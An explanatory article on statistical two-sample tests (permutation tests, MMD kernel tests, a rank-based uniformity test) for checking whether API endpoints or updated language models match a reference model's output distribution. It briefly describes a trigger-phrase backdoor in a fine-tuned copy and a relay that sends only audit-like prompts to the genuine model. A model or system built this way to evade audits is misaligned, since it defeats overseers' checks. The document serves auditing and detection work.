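# Statistical tests for whether two language models produce the same output distribution

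## What it means for two language models to behave the same

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and, in ordinary use, picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, so anyone who wants to know whether two models behave alike, or whether one model still behaves as it did last month, has to work from samples. The standard statistical tool for this is the two-sample test, which decides from two sets of samples whether they came from different distributions. Since 2024 several research groups have adapted it to language models. One use is to look for a value-relevant shift, meaning a change in how often a model expresses or acts on a preference, judgment or refusal that matters to the person testing. How small a shift such tests can detect, and how many samples they need, depends a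 good deal on how one defines "the same behavior".

Customers have the most immediate reason to ask whether two models behave the same, because many use a model through an API, an interface that sends prompts to someone else's servers, and cannot see which model runs there. The provider may have quantized the model (stored its weights at lower numerical precision to save money), fine-tuned it (trained it further) or swapped it for a cheaper one. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced a different output distribution from Meta's published weights. Unofficial resellers look worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of them in 187 academic papers, and 11 of the 24 endpoints they tested failed an identity fingerprint check. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash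 answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through the resellers.

Developers and regulators are concerned with slower changes. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that keeps fine-tuning a model after it has passed its safety evaluations and wants early warning of drastic, unintended changes in its behavior. It also describes a regulator who has certified a model and can access the deployed version only through an API. The company can probably tolerate small changes. The regulator may want to allow none, or may set an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference the parties agree in advance to ignore.

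### A model as a distribution over completions

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a prompt *x* and decoding settings *c*, such as the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities of the next token. The probability of a completion *y* made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_L is a product:

P(*y* | *x*, *c*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*, *c*) × p(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*, *c*) × … × p(*y*_L | *y*₁ … *y*_L₋₁, *x*, *c*)

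The output distribution gives the probability of each possible completion of the prompt under fixed settings. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible completions of 50 tokens. Nobody can write out all of their probabilities, and a tester sees only the completions the model returns.

A test of whether two models behave the same must give both exactly the same prompt, because even a change in punctuation can alter the output distribution. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. It answered "yes" 94.8 percent of the time when the question had dots after his initials and 87.0 percent when it didn't. The settings matter as much as the prompt, so a test result applies only to the settings used, some of which the tester may not be able to see. *Daily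 and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) lists the exact model snapshot and any hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider adds to the user's text) among the things that determine the distribution.

Comparing one answer from each model cannot show whether they behave the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that each answer is a single draw, so any difference between two answers may come from the sampling alone. Two different models can even agree with each other more often than one of them agrees with itself. If one model says yes to a moral question 57 percent of the time and another says yes 90 percent of the time, two answers from the first model agree 51 percent of the time, while an answer from the first agrees with an answer from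 the second 56 percent of the time.

Language models can give different answers when asked the same moral question again, and some vary much more than others. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When asked the same dilemma again at a fairly low temperature of 0.4, the models changed their verdict 4 to 13 percent of the time. GPT-4.1's verdicts hardly varied, while DeepSeek V3's were often spread over several categories. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that at temperature 1, only 40 percent of repeated questions got the same answer every time, with a range from 9.5 to 78.5 percent depending on the model and set-up. The two papers measure different things at different temperatures, but either result shows that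 comparing a single answer from each model is unreliable.

### Three claims of sameness

In the strongest sense, a tested model Q behaves the same as a reference model P if P(*y* | *x*, *c*) = Q(*y* | *x*, *c*) for every prompt *x* and every output *y*. Two copies of the same weights running on identical software with identical settings meet this condition, or come close enough that the difference doesn't matter in practice. Sampling cannot prove that two models meet it, because some prompts will always remain untested.

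Equality on a prompt distribution is a weaker condition than equality on every prompt. The tester picks a set of prompts, gives each a weight π(*x*), and claims only that π(*x*)P(*y* | *x*) = π(*x*)Q(*y* | *x*), so the models may differ on prompts with zero weight. Suppose someone fine-tunes a copy of a model to behave normally unless the prompt contains a trigger phrase. If no prompt in the test set contains the phrase, the copy equals the original on that prompt distribution and differs from it elsewhere. A reseller can get the same effect without training anything. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, consider a relay that inspects prompts and sends only those that look like an audit to the genuine model.

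A model can match a reference on one kind of prompt and differ on another. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the Llama-3.1 8B endpoint of the provider Fireworks passed on prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia paragraph and failed on coding and general instruction prompts. The pass means only that the test found no difference with about ten samples per prompt. The effects of ordinary fine-tuning seem harder to confine to one kind of prompt. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on code, their test could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time after one epoch. This is some evidence that accidental changes will show up on a reasonable set of prompts, but it comes from one small model, and a change in how a model words encyclopedia articles does not imply a change in its values.

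Equality of a behavior score is a weaker condition still. A behavior score B(*x*, *y*) is a number assigned to a completion for one property, such as toxicity or refusal (1 for a refusal, 0 for anything else). Two models are equal in this sense if the score has the same distribution under both when the prompts come from π. Their completions can still be very different. Gao and colleagues describe two versions of Llama-3.1 8B, one from the provider Perplexity and one heavily quantized, that each solved fewer than a tenth of a set of coding problems. The two look alike if completions are scored by whether the code works, but Perplexity's version returned wrong code and the quantized one returned gibberish. *AgentProv* (2026) tests only which of several equivalent software tools a model chooses to call, because a provider's system prompt will change the model's wording but need not change its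 choice of tool.

Pooling a score over prompts can hide differences in judgment as well as wording. For example, a reference model might answer yes to a dilemma about lying 60 percent of the time and to one about theft 40 percent of the time, while the tested model answers yes 40 percent of the time to the first and 60 percent to the second. Both models answer yes half the time overall, so their pooled scores match even though their rates differ by 20 points on each dilemma. Comparing the models prompt by prompt avoids this problem, and Miao and colleagues do this before they combine the results into one verdict.

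If two models produce the same distribution of text on a set of prompts, they also have the same distribution of scores on those prompts. A real difference in scores therefore implies a difference in text, but the text can differ without changing any score of interest. An omnibus test checks for any difference between the distributions. On raw text, it usually relies on a distance such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average features of the two sets of completions. A targeted test checks for a difference in one named property, which makes it more relevant to a question about values, provided that the score captures the value in question.

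### Hypotheses, errors and p-values

Each claim of sameness can serve as a null hypothesis, H₀, the statement that a test tries to refute. For a prompt distribution the pair of hypotheses is:

H₀: π(*x*)P(*y* | *x*) = π(*x*)Q(*y* | *x*) for every *x* and *y*
H₁: the two sides differ for at least one *x* and *y*

H₁ is the alternative hypothesis. A Type I error is declaring a difference when there is none, and a Type II error is missing a difference that exists. Before looking at any data, the tester sets the significance level α, the highest acceptable probability of a Type I error, usually 0.05. Power is the probability that the test detects a given difference. Acharyya and colleagues call a test valid if its Type I error rate is at most α, and consistent if its power approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. With enough samples, a consistent test will also detect differences too small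 to matter.

Sometimes more than one output distribution counts as legitimate. *API-TAIL* (2026) builds this into its null hypothesis, H₀, which is that at least one configuration in a set C of legitimate configurations generated the responses. Gao and colleagues applied the idea on a small scale by accepting the Llama weights at either of two common numerical precisions. They tested each endpoint against both and failed it only if both tests rejected. This rule keeps the false alarm rate at α but reduces the test's power.

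The test reduces the samples to one number, the test statistic, and reports a p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the statistic would have been at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the null hypothesis. It is not the probability that the models are the same. If the p-value is at or below α, the tester rejects H₀. Miao and colleagues note that a different model, a hidden prompt or an added search tool can all produce a rejection, and black-box testing alone cannot tell these causes apart. A large p-value establishes even less, because the same data would usually be unsurprising under many nonzero differences between the models.

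### The permutation test

To get a p-value one has to know how the statistic behaves when the models are the same. A tester who can sample freely from the reference model can find out directly, by drawing pairs of sample sets from it over and over. New completions cost money, though, and the permutation test makes do with the ones already in hand:

1. Compute a statistic that grows as the two sets of completions diverge, such as the gap between two percentages.
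2. Pool the completions and deal them at random into two sets of the original sizes, ignoring which model produced which.
3. Compute the statistic again, and repeat the reshuffling *m* times.
4. Count the reshuffles, *b*, whose statistic is at least as large as the original one. The p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

Statistics textbooks had long given this formula, but Phipson and Smyth complained in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (2010) that many software tools left out the added ones. Under the null hypothesis, *b* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to *m*, so the chance of a count of *b* or lower is exactly (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). The plain proportion *b*/*m* is too small. By their formula, using *b*/*m* as the p-value with α = 0.05 produces false alarms 9.5 percent of the time with 20 reshuffles and 5.1 percent of the time with 1,000. The correction hardly matters for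 a single test with many reshuffles, but it matters a lot when someone runs thousands of tests and accepts p-values of zero as correct.

The procedure suits text because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. It does assume exchangeability, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, every ordering of the pooled completions is equally probable. Rauba and colleagues stress that the tester must shuffle the completions themselves. Shuffling similarity scores between pairs of completions is invalid because two scores that share a completion are correlated. If each model receives each prompt a fixed number of times, the tester should reshuffle only among answers to the same prompt. An endpoint that stores old answers and returns them again violates exchangeability, because repeated copies of one answer add no information.

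### One model on two days

Suppose a tester puts one yes/no moral question to a single model 100 times on Monday and 100 times on Thursday, and counts 57 yeses on Monday and 49 on Thursday. Has the model's judgment changed? Under the null hypothesis both days share one rate, and the best estimate of it is 106 out of 200, or 53 percent. The standard error of the gap, its typical size from sampling alone, is

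√(0.53 × 0.47 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071,

or about 7 points. The observed gap of 8 points is 1.13 standard errors, and a normal curve gives p ≈ 0.26. A full permutation test gives about 0.32. The difference arises because reshuffled gaps move in steps of two points, and the smooth curve leaves out about half of the reshuffles that land on exactly eight. Either way the gap is ordinary sampling noise.

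The model may still have changed. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the counts, runs from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 6. If the true rates were 57 and 49 percent, a test of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five. The results for the two wordings of the Fisher question also differ by about 8 points, but the p-value there was practically zero because Acharyya and colleagues had collected 168,700 answers to each.

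Sampling on different days can itself produce a difference, even if the model hasn't changed. Tschisgale and Wulff sent one snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months, 6,930 times in all. The average score showed no long-term drift, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly rhythms, which accounted for about 20 percent of the variance and for swings of up to 14 points on a 100-point scale. The study covered only one problem and one model, and their explanation, that providers economize when their servers are busy, is a conjecture. Still, the swings are larger than the gap in the example. A p-value of 0.01 would have been good evidence that the answers differed between Monday and Thursday, but weak evidence that anyone had changed the model. If two models are available at once, the tester can avoid this problem by alternating queries between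 them. A model's past version can no longer be queried, so the best a tester can do when checking for changes over time is to spread each batch of questions over the same hours of a full week.

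## Kernel tests on the raw text of responses

For a yes/no question, a tester can compare the percentage of yes answers from each model. Free text has no such percentage because it can differ in many ways. Kernel tests instead convert each completion into a long list of numbers, called its features, and measure the distance between the two models' average features. This distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues developed its theory in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) and tested it on data from neuroscience, bioinformatics and database matching. Gao and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024.

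### Features, kernels and the distance between averages

Write φ(*y*) for the features of a completion *y*. They might be counts of every word in a dictionary, for instance. The MMD between a reference model P and a tested model Q is the squared distance between their average features:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖E_P[φ(*y*)] − E_Q[φ(*y*)]‖²

E_P[φ(*y*)] is the average of φ(*y*) over all the completions P can produce, weighted by their probabilities. Below, MMD means the squared distance, as in Gao and colleagues' paper, though Gretton and colleagues use the name for the unsquared distance.

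The list of features is often far too long to write out. A kernel *k*(*y*, *y*′) makes that unnecessary. It takes two completions and returns the sum of the products of their features, which is large when the two have a lot in common. Multiplying out the square above leaves a formula that contains only kernel values:

MMD(P, Q) = E[*k*, both completions from P] + E[*k*, both from Q] − 2 × E[*k*, one from each]

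So the MMD is large if completions from the same model resemble each other more than completions from different models do.

The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition. Suppose a tester scores completions with a weighted sum of the features, where the squared weights add up to no more than one. The largest difference that any choice of weights can produce between the two models' average scores is the square root of the MMD. Gretton and colleagues call the score that produces this difference the witness function. For a text *t*, it is proportional to the average similarity of *t* to P's completions minus its average similarity to Q's. After a test rejects, the tester can rank the completions by this function and read the ones at either end to see what kind of text each model produces more often.

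In practice the tester has *N* completions from each model and replaces the averages with sample averages:

estimate = (sum of *k* over pairs within P's sample) / *N*(*N* − 1) + (the same for Q) − 2 × (sum of *k* over pairs across the samples) / *N*²

The sums within a sample leave out the pairing of each completion with itself. These pairs always match perfectly, so including them would make each model look more consistent than it is and inflate the estimate. Leaving them out makes the estimate correct on average, but Gretton and colleagues point out that it can then be negative, even though the true MMD cannot.

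For comparisons with several prompts, Gao and colleagues set the kernel to zero for any two completions that answer different prompts. If all prompts have equal weight, the total is then proportional to the average of the MMDs for the individual prompts. An MMD cannot be negative, so a rise in yes answers to one dilemma cannot cancel out a fall on another, as it can with a pooled score.

Gao and colleagues computed most of their p-values by drawing 1,000 pairs of sample sets from the reference model. They then repeated some of the experiments with permutation tests on two models and found similar power.

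### A calculation by hand

Suppose each model answers one question four times. The reference model's completions are A, A, A and B, and the tested model's are B, B, B and A. The simplest kernel, the one-hot kernel, equals 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise.

There are 12 ordered pairs within the first sample once self-pairs are out, and 6 of them match, which gives an average of 0.5. The second sample also gives 0.5. Of the 16 pairs across the samples, 3 match on A and 3 on B, so the average is 0.375. The estimate is

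0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

Including self-pairs would have given 0.5, the squared distance between the observed frequencies (75 and 25 percent against 25 and 75 percent). Some of that distance is sampling noise, and leaving out the self-pairs subtracts the amount that noise is expected to contribute.

The pool contains four As and four Bs, and there are 70 ways to deal it into two sets of four:

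| As in the first set | Number of ways | MMD estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | −0.33 |
| 1 or 3 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 2.00 |

The estimate is at least 0.25 in 34 of the 70 deals, so the p-value is 34/70, or about 0.49. The samples are therefore no evidence of a difference, even though they look like mirror images of each other. With only four completions per model, even a complete separation into AAAA and BBBB gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.029. With forty completions per model in the original proportions, the p-value would be below 0.0001. The 70 estimates average exactly zero, as they should if the estimator is unbiased.

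The one-hot kernel works well when a model picks from a short list. *AgentProv* calls it the delta kernel and applies it to a model's choices between software tools. The statistic then reduces to the squared distance between two sets of frequencies.

### Universal kernels and small samples

The one-hot kernel has one feature for every possible string, so a model's average features are the probabilities it assigns to each string. Two models have the same average features only if their output distributions are identical. Gao and colleagues call a kernel universal if it has this property, meaning that the MMD is zero if and only if P = Q. Given enough samples, a test with a universal kernel will detect any difference between the two distributions.

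The test can need a very large number of completions to detect a difference. Suppose all the completions in both samples are different from one another, as usually happens when a model writes 50 tokens of free text at temperature 1. Every kernel value in the formula is then zero, and so is the estimate. Every reshuffle also gives zero, which counts as "at least as large" as the original, so the p-value is 1 and the test does not reject, even if one model writes in English and the other in Russian.

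Gao and colleagues measured the size of this problem. With about ten completions for each of 25 Wikipedia prompts, the one-hot test detected a hidden watermark or a change in a model's numerical precision 4 to 5 percent of the time. On coding prompts, where completions presumably repeat more often, it detected one heavily compressed model 77 percent of the time.

The all-substrings kernel is universal as well, but it gives partial credit. Its features count how often each possible substring occurs in the completion:

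*k*(*y*, *y*′) = Σ over substrings *s* of (count of *s* in *y*) × (count of *s* in *y*′)

This kernel gives two texts a positive score if they share words and phrases, even if neither repeats the other in full. For example, AB and BA share the substrings A and B, so they score 2, while the one-hot kernel gives them 0. Gao and colleagues found this kernel so slow to compute that they estimated its power from 20 simulated tests instead of 100. It also needed more samples than the simpler kernel they recommended.

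According to Gretton and colleagues, the set of features must be rich enough to separate different distributions but restricted enough for sample averages to converge quickly. They also stress that no test can guarantee good performance at a fixed sample size without some assumption about the distributions. Choosing a kernel for text means making such an assumption by guessing where the models are likely to differ.

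### The Hamming kernel and the differences it misses

The kernel that Gao and colleagues recommend counts the positions at which two completions have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *y*′) = number of positions *i* with *y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ

It takes its name from the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. A special padding token fills up short completions so that all have the same length. The features behind this kernel record which token stands at each position, so their averages are the frequencies of each token at each position. The MMD becomes

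MMD(P, Q) = Σ over positions *i* and tokens *v* of [P(*y*ᵢ = *v*) − Q(*y*ᵢ = *v*)]²

usually divided by the length so that it doesn't grow with longer texts. Completions no longer need to be identical for the test to work. If the tested model starts its answers with "The" more often than the reference model does, a handful of samples may be enough to show it.

The formula depends only on the token frequencies at each position, so the test cannot distinguish models that differ only in which tokens occur together. For example, if one model answers AA or BB with equal probability and another answers AB or BA with equal probability, both put A and B equally often in each position, and every term in the sum is zero. The Hamming test cannot tell these models apart with any number of samples, even though they never give the same answer. Both universal kernels separate them easily.

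A value-relevant shift can take this form. For example, a prompt might describe the same act committed by a man and by a woman and ask for a one-word verdict on each. Suppose one model answers "wrong wrong" half the time and "fine fine" the other half, while another splits evenly between "wrong fine" and "fine wrong". The Hamming MMD between them is zero, although the second model never gives the man and the woman the same verdict. An exact zero like this must be rare in ordinary prose, since a model that combines words differently will nearly always change the frequency of some words too.

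The exponential Hamming kernel does not have this gap. It equals *e*^(−λ*d*), where *d* is the Hamming distance and λ is a positive number that the tester chooses. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) notes that this kernel is a product over positions, whereas the plain Hamming kernel is a sum, so its features include combinations of tokens. In the AA/BB example its MMD is (1 − *e*^−λ)², or about 0.40 for λ = 1. With λ = 1, however, two texts of 50 tokens that differ at 40 positions get a score of *e*^−40, which is practically zero, so on long texts the kernel starts to behave like the one-hot kernel. A tiny λ prevents that but makes it behave like the plain Hamming kernel again. *Zero Flux* (2026), which compares distributions over symbol sequences and images, averages several exponential Hamming kernels.

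Position matters in another way that has more practical consequences. Consider these three answers, with each word as one token:

- I think lying is usually wrong
- I do think lying is usually wrong
- I think lying is usually fine

The first two answers mean the same thing, but the inserted "do" shifts every later word one place to the right, so they match only at "I" over seven positions. The first and third answers express opposite judgments but match at six of the seven positions, counting the padding at the end. A model that starts habitually adding a word near the beginning of its answers can therefore produce a large Hamming MMD even if its opinions haven't changed, while reversing a verdict in the last word may change the MMD very little.

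To account for insertions and deletions, Gao and colleagues tried a kernel equal to *e* to the power of minus the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It did much worse than the Hamming kernel. On Llama-3 8B, it detected an 8-bit version 16 percent of the time, against 79 percent for the Hamming kernel. The reason is probably the exponential again, since long completions are almost always many edits apart.

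### How well the Hamming test works in simulations

To measure power, Gao and colleagues needed pairs of models known to differ. They used full-precision open-weight models as references and made altered versions by storing the weights with 16, 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 32, or by adding a watermark, which nudges the model's choice of tokens so that its text can later be recognized. The prompts were 25 random fragments of 100 characters from Wikipedia in five languages, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They ran each comparison 100 times at a significance level of 5 percent and repeated everything with ten different sets of prompts.

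The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4 percent with ten completions per prompt, or 250 per model. It needed fewer samples than the other kernel tests and two classical tests based on counting identical strings, and it lost the least power as completions got longer.

The exception was the 16-bit version, which the Hamming test rarely detected at ten samples per prompt. Its power rose only slowly with more samples, while other tests reached full power given enough. Gao and colleagues conclude that 16-bit and 32-bit weights differ in ways the Hamming kernel hardly captures, so the gap in its theory seems to affect real models at least somewhat.

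The median also conceals a great deal of variation between models. These are the percentages of tests that detected each change at ten completions per prompt:

| Reference model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 89 | 30 |
| OLMo 7B | 47 | 99 | 36 |
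| Gemma-2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75 | 63 | 24 |

The test rejected 4 to 7 percent of the time when comparing a full-precision model with itself, so a power of 6 or 8 percent means that it detected essentially nothing. An 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B may be very close to the original, in which case the low power doesn't reflect a flaw in the test. Even so, nobody can assume 77 percent power for a model they haven't tried.

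The choice of prompts matters about as much. In one comparison, the test always detected the 8-bit version when all the prompts came from French or Spanish Wikipedia, but only about a quarter of the time with German or Russian prompts and 11 percent of the time with English ones. Detection was not systematically harder on more open-ended tasks. Using more prompts, with the same number of completions for each, increased power.

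The test is also quite sensitive to fine-tuning. It could detect a single epoch of training on code, which was only 42 steps on 1,000 examples at a very low learning rate. Power rose sooner when the training text came from Wikipedia, as the test prompts did.

Substituting a different model is even easier to detect, although this comparison used characters instead of tokens because models divide text into tokens differently and many APIs return only the finished text. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap 100 percent of the time, except for swaps within the Llama family. The hardest to detect was Llama-3.1 8B in place of Llama-3.1 70B, which the test caught 53 percent of the time. It caught the reverse swap 75 percent of the time. The rates differ because the test simulates the null distribution from the reference model.

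Working with characters lowers power against subtler changes. For Llama-3 8B, power against the 8-bit version dropped from 79 to 30 percent, and raising it to 96 percent took 50 completions per prompt. Drawing extra samples from the reference model alone helps only slightly, and surprisingly, so does knowing that model's exact probabilities. Gao and colleagues tried tests that use the probability of each observed completion under the reference model. The best of these did better than the kernel test with fewer than about 1,000 samples and worse with more. They suspect that these tests are biased because they ignore completions that didn't occur. Other ways of using a local copy of the reference model may work better. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reports higher power than earlier methods when the number of queries is small.

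### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues used the Hamming test to audit 31 commercial endpoints, through which nine companies served four Llama models. They collected the samples in July and August 2024, so the results describe the services only as they were then. One of the nine companies, Anyscale, withdrew its endpoints during the study.

They used a stricter significance level of 1 percent, collected about ten completions per prompt, and compared characters instead of tokens. Because chance could sway a single test, they repeated each one on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half the tests rejected. The most expensive single audit cost 93 cents. They also had to format their own prompts the same way the providers did. For example, the standard template for Llama-3.1 inserts the current date, but they could tell from the token counts the APIs reported that the providers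 left it out. If they had missed this, they could have failed endpoints over a harmless difference in the prompt.

The 11 failures were all four endpoints from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Perplexity failed on every set of prompts, and its completions were unusually alike. When the prompt was an article about a book of interviews, the genuine model's completions named different publishers and years, while three completions from Perplexity all gave St. Martin's Press and 1988.

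The 20 passes are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues ran the same procedure on altered models of their own and found that it detected 4-bit versions of all four Llama models every time. For 8-bit versions, it detected the two 70B models 100 and 92 percent of the time and the two 8B models 0 and 12 percent of the time. A provider could therefore have served an 8-bit Llama-3 8B with almost no risk of failing. Together.ai, which disclosed that it quantized models, passed every test. (One of the paper's authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The paper declares this and states that the company learned of the work only on its public release.)

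*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes covert substitution as difficult to detect because a customer can usually only send prompts and read the answers. The weak results for small 8-bit models fit that view. A provider could make detection even harder by replacing only some of the responses, since the MMD is proportional to the square of the share replaced.

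### MMD as an effect size

The MMD is a distance, so it can also indicate how much two models differ, which a p-value cannot do. With about 100 completions per prompt, Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family tended to be closer together than models of similar size. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was 0.03 away from the genuine model, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo is from Llama-3 8B. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tries using the same statistic to identify which of several candidates a given model descends from, by ranking the candidates from the smallest MMD to the largest.

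It is less clear whether a larger MMD means a more important change. On the coding prompts, Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints or model versions with the gap in the share of problems they solved. The R² was 0.392, so a linear fit accounts for about 39 percent of the variation. The MMD also doesn't show which of the two performs better. The full-precision Llama-3.1 8B solved 67 percent of the problems, while Azure's version solved 72 percent and Groq's 26 percent. Even the 16-bit version, which the audit accepted as legitimate, solved only 39 percent.

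Gao and colleagues recommend treating a large MMD as a reason to read the completions, which seems right. A small MMD is weaker evidence that nothing important has changed, at least with the Hamming kernel, because a model can reverse its answer on whether lying is acceptable by changing a single word.

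## Tests that reduce each response to a score or a fixed choice

A kernel test compares whole texts, so its result is affected by many words unrelated to the difference a tester is looking for. The tester can instead reduce each completion to one number or category before comparing the models. The number might be a word count, a sentiment score or a measure of how typical the text is, and the category might be yes or no.

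A rough calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose every answer has 50 words. One is a verdict, and the other 49 each vary independently between two equally common alternatives. Two models choose the 49 words in the same way, but the first gives the verdict "wrong" 60 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. With 50 answers from each model and a significance level of 5 percent, a test on the verdict alone detects the difference about 60 percent of the time. A Hamming kernel test on the whole answers detects it only about 10 percent of the time, because sampling noise from the 49 irrelevant words hides the change in the verdict. If the models differ in one of the other 49 words instead, the test on the verdict will reject 5 percent of the time, the same rate as for identical models, however many answers the tester collects.

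### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use a score that applies to text on any subject. They have in mind a customer who pays for every answer from an API but also has a genuine copy of the model on local hardware, where extra answers cost little. Their test therefore takes one response per prompt from the tested model and many from the reference model:

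1. Choose *n* prompts. Send each one once to the tested model and *m* times to the reference model. (Zhu and colleagues set both numbers to 100.)
2. Give every response a log-rank score. At each position, sort the vocabulary by the probability that the reference model assigns to each possible next token, find the rank of the token that actually appears there, and take the logarithm. The score is the average over the response.
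3. For each prompt, work out what fraction of the reference model's responses score lower than the tested model's response. If some have the same score, count a random share of them as lower.
4. Test whether the *n* fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In symbols, the fraction for prompt *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (number of reference scores below *s*ᵢ + *U*ᵢ × number of reference scores equal to *s*ᵢ) / *m*

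where *s*ᵢ is the score of the tested model's response and *U*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. For example, a response of three tokens with ranks 1, 4 and 2 has logarithms of 0, 1.39 and 0.69, so its score is 0.69. If 60 of the 100 reference responses score lower, 10 score the same and *U* happens to be 0.3, then *r* is 0.63.

If the two models are the same, the tested model's response is another draw from the reference distribution and is equally likely to have any rank among the others, so *r* is uniform. The random share of ties is necessary because short answers often coincide. Without it, *r* would cluster at a few values even for identical models.

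For step 4, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the fractions from smallest to largest and compares each with the value it would have if they were perfectly evenly spaced:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

With four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the observed fractions are 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, then ω² is about 0.34 and the p-value is about 0.1. All four responses are less typical than the median reference response, but four prompts are too few to conclude anything.

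Step 2 requires the reference model's probabilities. The tested model may return a text that the reference model never produced, and the tester has to know how the reference model would have ranked each token in that text given the preceding tokens. In practice, the reference model must therefore have open weights. The tester needs only the text from the tested model.

In theory, the test could detect any difference if every possible response had its own score. Log-rank is an average over tokens, so many different responses share a score. It measures how typical a text is of the reference model, and two texts that give opposite advice can be equally typical. Zhu and colleagues chose log-rank from five candidates, including the ordinary log-likelihood, because it best separated original models from altered ones in their experiments.

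Step 4 pools the fractions from all prompts, so opposite changes on different prompts can also cancel out, as they do in any pooled score. Suppose the reference model chooses between two one-word verdicts and gives the likelier one 60 percent of the time on every dilemma. The tested model gives that verdict 80 percent of the time on half of the dilemmas and 40 percent on the rest. Its fractions are too low on the first half and too high on the second, but the pooled fractions are uniform, so the test would have almost no chance of detecting the change.

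### Its power against two other tests

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with a character-level Hamming kernel test and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the same log-rank scores, pooled over all prompts. Each test could use 100 responses from the tested model, of up to 30 tokens at temperature 0.5. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The kernel test needs repeated responses to the same prompt, so they divided its 100 responses among ten prompts.

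They assumed a provider who answers only some requests with an altered model. They varied that share from 0 to 100 percent, measured the power at each level, and took the area under the resulting curve. An area of 1 would mean certain detection at every level, while a test that only produced false alarms 5 percent of the time would have an area of 0.05. These are the results for models stored at lower precision:

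| Altered model | Rank-based test | Hamming MMD | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

At 4 bits, the rank-based test is clearly better than the kernel test for Gemma, somewhat better for Mistral and about equal for Llama. At 8 bits, none of the tests works well. On coding and math prompts, detection was feasible in eight comparisons. The rank-based test did better in six of them according to the paper's tables, although the figure in its text is seven. The kernel test did better in the other two, both on coding prompts.

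The Kolmogorov–Smirnov figures probably understate how well such a test can detect differences using log-rank scores. When the same model ran on two types of graphics card, this test rejected at most 0.4 percent of the time, far below the nominal 5 percent. The standard threshold is probably too strict because both pools of scores cover the same prompts, which makes them more alike than two independent samples would be. A permutation test that reshuffled scores within prompts would avoid this problem.

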